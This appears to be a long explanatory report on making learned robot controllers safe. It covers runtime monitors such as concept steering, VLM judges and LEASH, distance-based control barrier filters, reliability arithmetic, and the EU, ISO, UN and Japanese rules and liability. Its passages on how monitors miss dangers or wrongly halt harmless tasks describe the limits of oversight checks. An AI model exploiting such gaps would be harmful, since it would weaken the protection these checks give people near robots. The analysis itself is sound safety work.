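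When the robot is working, software expresses the current hidden state as a mixture of these directions. If $z_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the mixture, the risk score is

$$s = \sum_i w_i\,|z_i|$$

If the score $s$ exceeds a threshold, the software reduces the amounts of the most dangerous concepts and passes the altered hidden state to the part of the model that chooses movements. In an invented example, "knife" has a weight of 0.9 and an amount of 0.6, so it contributes 0.54 to the score. That alone is enough to trigger the correction if the threshold is 0.5. Reducing the amount by 80% lowers it to 0.12.

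Wen and colleagues report that this method cut the success rate of harmful requests by more than 70%, while the models remained about as good at harmless tasks. The method is quick to add to an existing model, but it assigns weights to single concepts, and danger often lies in a combination, such as a knife and a toddler. A threshold low enough to stop a robot handing a knife to a toddler could also interfere with slicing bread. And because the robot carries on with a weakened representation of the knife instead of stopping, someone would need to check what the arm then does with the knife.

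Another approach uses a second model to decide whether the robot may move. Chen and colleagues had a VLM judge each task at the start and then about every 20 steps, and hold the arm still if the task looked dangerous. The VLM caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no cases of property damage, such as throwing away a ring. It also stopped a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category. On average, it caught 77% of dangers and wrongly stopped 10% of harmless tasks. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a system with these error rates would stop about eight dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones in every 10,000, so users would probably switch it off.

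Huang's system, LEASH, uses a separate decision model to review the whole task, then every action, and then every step that can't be undone, each time with the camera images. Huang reports that LEASH reduced harm for all six models, in simulation and on physical robots, with little loss of performance or time. The extra check before irreversible steps makes sense because some mistakes, such as pouring out a bottle, can't be corrected afterwards. But a decision model can miss the same dangers as the model it supervises, particularly if both rely on the same camera.

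### A speed limit that depends on distance

A mathematical filter on movements needs no opinion about knives or babies. It needs only the distance from the robot to the nearest person, and it changes a movement only when the robot would approach too fast. Let $d$ be that distance and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed. The safety margin is

$$h = d - d_{\min}$$

which has the same form as the margins in ForesightSafety-VLA. If the model asks for a velocity $u_{\text{model}}$, the filter chooses the velocity $u$ that solves

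$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

The method allows only movements for which the margin shrinks no faster than $a$ times its current size, and picks the one closest to the model's choice. Engineers call $h$ a control barrier function, and Lyu and colleagues list the method among the standard ways to enforce safety constraints on a machine.

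Take a minimum distance of 0.2 m and $a = 1$ per second, with a person who is standing still.

| Distance to the person | Margin $h$ | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | none |
| 0.15 m | −0.05 m | must move away at 0.05 m/s or faster |

If the model wants to approach at 0.2 m/s from half a metre away, the filter leaves the movement alone. If it wants to move at 0.4 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach to 0.3 m/s and keeps the sideways part. Even if the model keeps pushing towards the person, the margin can only shrink as

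$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-at}$$

The hand starts 0.5 m away, is 0.31 m away after one second and about 0.21 m away after three, and never gets closer than 0.2 m. A simple rule that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within half a metre would also protect people, but in a busy kitchen it would keep the robot stopped for much of the day.

A larger $a$ lets the robot work faster but requires harder braking. With $a = 4$, the hand may approach at 1.2 m/s from half a metre away, but it then has to brake at $a^2h$, or 4.8 m/s², compared with 0.3 m/s² when $a = 1$. If the motors can't brake that hard, people are no longer protected by the calculation.

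The filter is especially useful with a model like π0, which moves the arm for half a second between camera images. A filter with its own distance sensor can correct each command during that half second. The filter doesn't depend on how the model works, so a developer can replace the model without redesigning the filter.

The safety proof holds only if the robot knows the distance to the person and can carry out the correction. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 10 cm, the hand may come within 10 cm of the person instead of 20. If someone half a metre away walks towards the hand at 1.4 m/s, the hand has to retreat at 1.1 m/s to satisfy the condition. An arm with a wall behind it can't do that, which is one reason safety standards require separation distances that allow for walking speed.

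The filter does not account for anyone the sensors miss. If they miss a resident who has fallen behind the bed, the filter measures only the distance to the carer in the doorway and lets the arm swing at full speed. Lyu and colleagues argue that robots need better perception and control, and that adding a filter afterwards is not enough. Their results support this, because the poor images and cramped spaces that made the models less safe would also make distances harder to measure.

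A robot that must stay 20 cm away from a person can't hand over a cup or turn someone in bed. For those tasks, an engineer could filter force instead of distance, with $h$ as the permitted force minus the measured force, but as with AIREC, there are no force limits for frail people to base this on.

The filter cannot detect harm that involves no collision, whatever its distance and force settings. It would allow a robot to mix the cleaning products, throw away the ring or put the wrong tablets on the table. With the toddler and the knife, it would slow the robot's hand as it approached and stop it 20 cm away, where the child could reach out and take the blade.

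## Standards and laws for machines whose behaviour is learned

An emergency stop or a speed filter protects people only if it works when needed. Engineers have a proven method for showing that switches, scanners and other simple parts will do so, but the method does not work for a large neural network. Most standards and laws therefore focus on the equipment around the model, and regulators are still deciding what to require of the model itself.

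### From a list of hazards to a failure rate

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out the usual procedure. A manufacturer defines what the machine is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely each one is to injure someone and how badly. The manufacturer must eliminate each hazard if possible, add protection such as a guard or an automatic stop if not, and use warnings and training only for the risk that remains. For a robot that serves tea, the manufacturer would therefore start with a lukewarm drink in a lidded cup, then add a sensor that detects children, and finally add a label telling carers to watch the robot.

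Each protective function then gets a reliability target. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard, grades functions by how often they fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves them unable to act when needed. A needless stop is a nuisance but does not count as a dangerous failure. For robots, a common target is less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Nobody runs a stop circuit for a million hours to check this. Engineers calculate the rate from failure records for the parts. If a robot has two separate stop circuits, either of which can cut the power, the rate at which both end up out of action is roughly

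$$\text{rate} \approx \lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dangerous failure rate of one circuit, $T$ is the time between checks, and $\beta$ is the share of failures whose cause, such as a flood, disables both circuits at once. If each circuit fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the robot checks both every eight hours, and $\beta$ is 2%, both circuits will be down about once in five million hours, one-fiftieth as often as a single circuit would fail.

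Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so duplicating a learned model does little to reduce it. Two copies of the same VLA will usually misread the same scene in the same way. With $\beta$ close to 100%, the pair fails about as often as one copy.

### Three million hours without a failure

Software makes the same mistake whenever the same situation arises, unlike a worn relay, which fails at random. To guard against such mistakes in conventional safety software, engineers write down exactly what the program must do, review the code and test every branch. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such specification and no branches that a reviewer could read, so engineers can only test the model as a whole.

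If dangerous failures occur at a steady rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5% at that rate:

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3\text{ million hours}$$

That is about 340 years for one robot running day and night. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A thousand robots could finish the original test in a little over four months, but the developer may replace the model before the test is over.

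An update can invalidate evidence gathered on the old version because the new version may fail in situations that the old one handled well. Engineers can rerun their recorded tests to catch problems they already know about, but these tests provide little evidence about rare problems.

Even three million hours of operation would be evidence only about places like those where the robots ran, because the failure rate depends on how often the model encounters situations it misreads. A model that mistakes a person under a white duvet for an empty bed could work for years in a factory and fail on its first night in a care home.

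### A safety-rated layer around the model

Developers usually leave the model unrated and surround it with simple protective functions that engineers can rate. A laser scanner might cut power to the motors when someone comes too close, while a separate controller limits speed and force. Developers can then update the model as often as they like, provided the scanner and the limits remain valid for everything the robot might do.

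The scanner has to react while the person is still far enough away. In simplified form, the separation distance is

$$S = v_p\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + c$$

where $v_p$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's, $t_r$ the reaction time, $t_b$ the braking time, $a$ the robot's deceleration and $c$ an allowance for sensor error. Safety standards commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, so with a reaction time of one second the person covers 1.6 metres before the robot has begun to brake. The table assumes a robot moving towards the person at 1 metre a second, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and an allowance of 20 centimetres.

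| Reaction time | Person walks | Robot travels | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.51 m |
| 1 second | 2.40 m | 1.25 m | 3.85 m |
| 2 seconds | 4.00 m | 2.25 m | 6.45 m |

A rated scanner can react in about a tenth of a second. A planner that accepts one image a second, like the streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2, may need more than a second. With a one-second reaction, the robot needs 3.85 metres of separation from a person, which is longer than many bedrooms. Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed reduces this only to about 2.3 metres, because the person's own movement accounts for most of the distance.

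A robot that gives hands-on care has to touch the person, so the separation distance is zero. The safety-rated layer can limit only force and speed, and nobody yet knows what force is safe for a frail shoulder. The layer also can't detect whether the robot is pressing on the right place.

Rated protection usually depends on a safe state, a condition the machine can enter when anything goes wrong. A fixed arm has one, but a humanoid on two legs or a robot holding a resident does not. The designers of such robots would have to rate a function that keeps working after a fault, which is harder than rating one that only has to cut a circuit.

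### Which standard covers which machine

ISO, the international standards body, divides robots by where they work, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. According to OEM Magazine (2025), its 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years. The new edition makes functional-safety requirements explicit, adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, including its force limits. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard does not cover healthcare, service or consumer robots.

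Most robots in care homes instead come under ISO 13482. The revised text, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, accounts for physical contact between robots and people but excludes medical uses. Legged robots are to get their own standard, ISO 25785-1, because the rules for industrial robots do not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the rules for driverless trucks exclude machines that balance actively. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the new standard to workplaces closed to the public.

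For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers danger from a system that works as designed. Ford's cruise control, which did not respond to stationary cars at high speed, is an example of the second kind of danger. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the model, show that the training data cover the intended conditions and keep monitoring the system in use. It is a "publicly available specification", a form ISO uses when a subject is not ready for a full standard.

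| Standard | Machines covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including most care robots | Revision of the 2014 edition in final draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in industry | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |

ISO 25785-1, which is unfinished, would cover Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz. It would not cover cinnamon, a humanoid that patrols a Japanese care home, although the people cinnamon might fall on are frailer than factory workers. Cinnamon's maker would have to use ISO 13482 instead. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), a project to set common requirements for industrial and service robots, was still a working draft in January.

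### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are mostly voluntary, but in the EU a maker who follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements that standard covers. Those requirements change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, according to RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*.

The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not make them act outside a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year. Requiring a defined task is awkward for a general-purpose robot, whose main selling point is that its owner can ask it to do almost anything.

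Where machine learning performs the safety function itself, the maker also needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Such systems make up two of the six categories on a European Parliament list, which also includes vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered tools. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's machinery expert group, an assessor is obligatory for all six categories, while makers of many other hazardous machines can certify themselves if they fully apply recognised standards.

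The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. It could cover only machines that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a VLA whose parameters the developer has frozen. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads it more broadly, arguing that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from training, whether or not the learning continues, so most machine-learning components with a safety function would count. The broader reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a frozen model can misjudge a scene as badly as one that is still learning. The official guide to the regulation was still being prepared in April 2026.

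Suppose two makers sell the same care robot with the same VLA. One relies on the model to notice people and stop the arm, so a notified body must assess it. The other uses a conventional rated scanner for this, so these two categories don't apply. This gives makers a reason to choose the safer design, but it also means that no outsider has to check whether the second robot's model would, for example, hand a child scalding tea.

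Some older requirements are also hard for these robots to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over or have a means of anchorage, but a walking humanoid can't be bolted to the floor. Nothing a machine holds may fall if the power fails, and AIREC may be holding a person. The regulation makes some allowances. A machine needs no emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. Where current technology cannot meet a requirement, the maker must come as close as possible, though an assessor and a maker could easily disagree about how close is possible.

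### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. A care home would need someone with the time and authority to do this. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs long periods of concentration, so having a carer watch a robot all night is not an acceptable safeguard.

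The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as recruitment, they apply from 2 December 2027. Under the Omnibus, the high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

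*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani (2026), both of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), are less confident in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They object that makers may rely on technical standards in the meantime, although standards cannot create protections that legislation doesn't guarantee. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the result depends on what the Commission writes. There is a gap of about 18 months, between January 2027 and August 2028, but robots will already be subject to the Machinery Regulation's own rules for self-evolving systems during that time.

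The Omnibus also changes the definition of a safety component, which may matter more than the delay. The definition excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. A VLA that moves a robot arm beside a resident is therefore probably a safety component, even if its maker sells it as a convenience. But the high-risk rules apply only if the product also needs an outside assessment, and a robot with a conventional scanner may not need one. The oversight duty could then not apply to the robot's model at all, depending on how the Commission words the new requirements.

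### When a care robot becomes a medical device

EU law decides whether a machine is a medical device mainly by the purpose its manufacturer states. It qualifies if that purpose is to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease, or to relieve or compensate for an injury or disability. A companion robot sold to detect depression very likely qualifies, while one that only chats does not. A robot that turns people so that staff can change the sheets might not qualify, but it would if its maker advertised it for preventing bedsores. Makers in the EU commonly sell patient hoists as medical devices in the lowest risk class, so a robot that lifts disabled people would probably qualify too.

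The classification determines how much evidence the maker needs. A medical device needs a clinical evaluation, which for a new kind of machine often means trials with patients. A notified body must also assess devices in the higher risk classes. The Omnibus moved only machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime, so a medical robot in those classes seems to remain under it and would have to meet the Act's oversight duty from August 2028.

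Japan also classifies these machines by their intended purpose. Cyberdyne sells one version of its powered suit HAL there as a medical device for treating walking disorders, and another as a non-medical device for supporting carers' backs. The technology is similar, but Cyberdyne had to show a medical benefit for the first. Makers therefore have a financial reason to avoid medical claims, and a care home cannot assume that a robot without medical approval has been found harmless.

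### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving with largely the same technical content. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries write the first, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own law, which suits the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. Under the second, UN Regulation No. 185, an approval from one participating country counts in the others.

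In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but No. 185 will take longer. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice giving countries six months to object. No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

The texts cover systems that do all the driving, from Level 3 upwards, so they do not apply to a Level 2 car like the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A car they cover must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Waymo's crash record compares its cars with ordinary traffic, so it does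 not directly show that they meet this benchmark.

The UN did not set a driving test that every car must pass. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, as saying that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. Authorities audit how the manufacturer finds and fixes problems, the car records data around safety-related events, and the manufacturer reports on performance after sale. This approach suits learned models, because a developer could train a model to pass a fixed set of tests. However, authorities need enough expertise to challenge the manufacturer's safety case. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

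### What goes into an assurance case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UN rules use a safety case instead of a single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

The driverless truck company Aurora published the framework for its safety case in 2021. Its main claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that a vehicle drives proficiently when everything works, that it stays safe when something fails, that the company keeps finding and correcting problems, that the vehicle withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Each claim is divided into smaller ones until they can be supported with evidence. To support the claim about failures, engineers might list every sensor that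 could fail, disconnect each one on a test track and record whether the truck pulls over safely.

This structure lets a critic point to the exact step that fails. For example, if a developer offered a driving model's written reasons as proof that it had understood the scene, a critic could cite the experiments in which Alpamayo's text and trajectory disagreed. After an update, the developer can identify which claims depend on the changed model and renew the evidence for only those, though for a VLA that might be most of them.

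Aurora's public framework lists its claims without the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the argument. Soon after its first driverless deliveries in 2025, the company put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora considered this unnecessary for safety. An assurance case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger. Regulators therefore need people whose job is to look for flaws in these arguments.

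### Japan's mixture of permits and guidance

Japan has no counterpart to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Its 2025 AI law promotes development, sets no fines and leaves most expectations to guidance. Older laws govern physical safety. Employers must fence off an industrial robot unless a risk assessment shows that people can safely work beside it. The rule exempts machines whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less, regardless of their software.

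Japan is stricter about cars. Since April 2023, a Level 4 service has needed a permit from the prefecture, and the operator must appoint someone to supervise it, on board or remotely. That would be a substantial change for a company like Waymo, whose staff respond to requests but do not watch the cars continuously.

None of these regimes fully covers care robots. The government helps care homes buy them and, through the project at Tohoku University, funds work on the safety criteria that the robots still lack. Relying on guidance lets Japan adapt quickly as models change, but a care home that follows the guidance has less assurance that its robot is safe than a buyer whose robot had to be approved by an independent assessor.

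### The argument about delay

European makers of construction, garden, materials-handling and machine-tool equipment asked the Commission to postpone the new requirements, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. They argued that they could not choose a design with confidence because nobody had settled what "self-evolving" means. They wanted the AI provisions to apply no sooner than 24 months after the official interpretation was complete. In a later version of their paper, they estimated that complying with the cybersecurity rules would cost more than one million euros per platform, and up to five million for some makers. A million euros adds 100 euros to the cost of each robot when spread over 10,000 robots but 20,000 euros when spread over 50, so the burden is heaviest for small firms with new machines.

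The broader case against fixed rules is that delay also hurts people. If a robot could prevent the back injuries carers get from lifting by hand, every year spent waiting for approval would mean more of those injuries. Standards that take eight years to develop may also describe technology that no one uses any more.

ETUC replied that a delay would increase uncertainty, and that outside assessment matters most for machines in which AI performs a safety function. Safety engineers can add that the law mostly requires results rather than particular designs. A maker that can't prove its model safe may still sell the robot with a rated scanner and force limits, and improve the model later. The industry groups dropped the request about AI from the later version of their paper without giving a reason.

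For care robots, the engineers currently have the better argument. AIREC can't yet lift an adult and has no published injury rate, so the rules aren't keeping it out of care homes. The complaint about unclear definitions is stronger, because vague definitions cost makers money without protecting anyone. Clear official guidance on frozen models would help both sides more than a postponement.

### Who is liable for an injury

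Suppose a care home's robot presses too hard while turning a resident and breaks a rib. The robot's model got the resident's posture wrong, its maker had set the force limit too high, and the home had left it with an untrained night worker.

The new EU Product Liability Directive, which each member state has to put into national law, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so the resident can claim against the robot's maker and, if the model was defective, the model's supplier. She has to show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if it is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. The maker can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory if an update under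 its control introduced the defect.

The care home's liability depends on national law, usually on whether it failed to take reasonable care. The EU had planned a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

If several parties are liable for the same injury, the resident can generally recover the full amount from any one of them. If her damages were 100,000 euros, she might collect all of it from the robot maker. If a court then put the model supplier's share at 30% and the home's at 20%, the maker could seek 30,000 euros from the supplier and 20,000 from the home. If the home had gone bankrupt, the maker would bear the loss of that 20,000 instead of the resident.

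Contracts affect only this second stage. Google DeepMind warns that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and that using them safely is the user's responsibility. Its model card for ER 2 also rules out safety-critical work. A robot maker that ignored these warnings would probably have to pay a larger share of the compensation, but such terms cannot cancel an injured resident's rights under the directive.

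Japan's product liability law covers physical goods, including the software inside them, but not software alone. The resident would therefore first seek compensation from the robot's maker, and from the home for failing in its duty of care. To get compensation from the model supplier, she would normally have to prove that the supplier was at fault.

In either place, the outcome may depend on who has the data. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The logs required by the Machinery Regulation only partly solve this, because makers have to keep them only to prove compliance to national authorities. An injured person may need a court order to see them, which the new directive makes easier to obtain. Without such records, people can easily blame the night worker, who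 was nearest to the robot but had the least influence over how it behaved.
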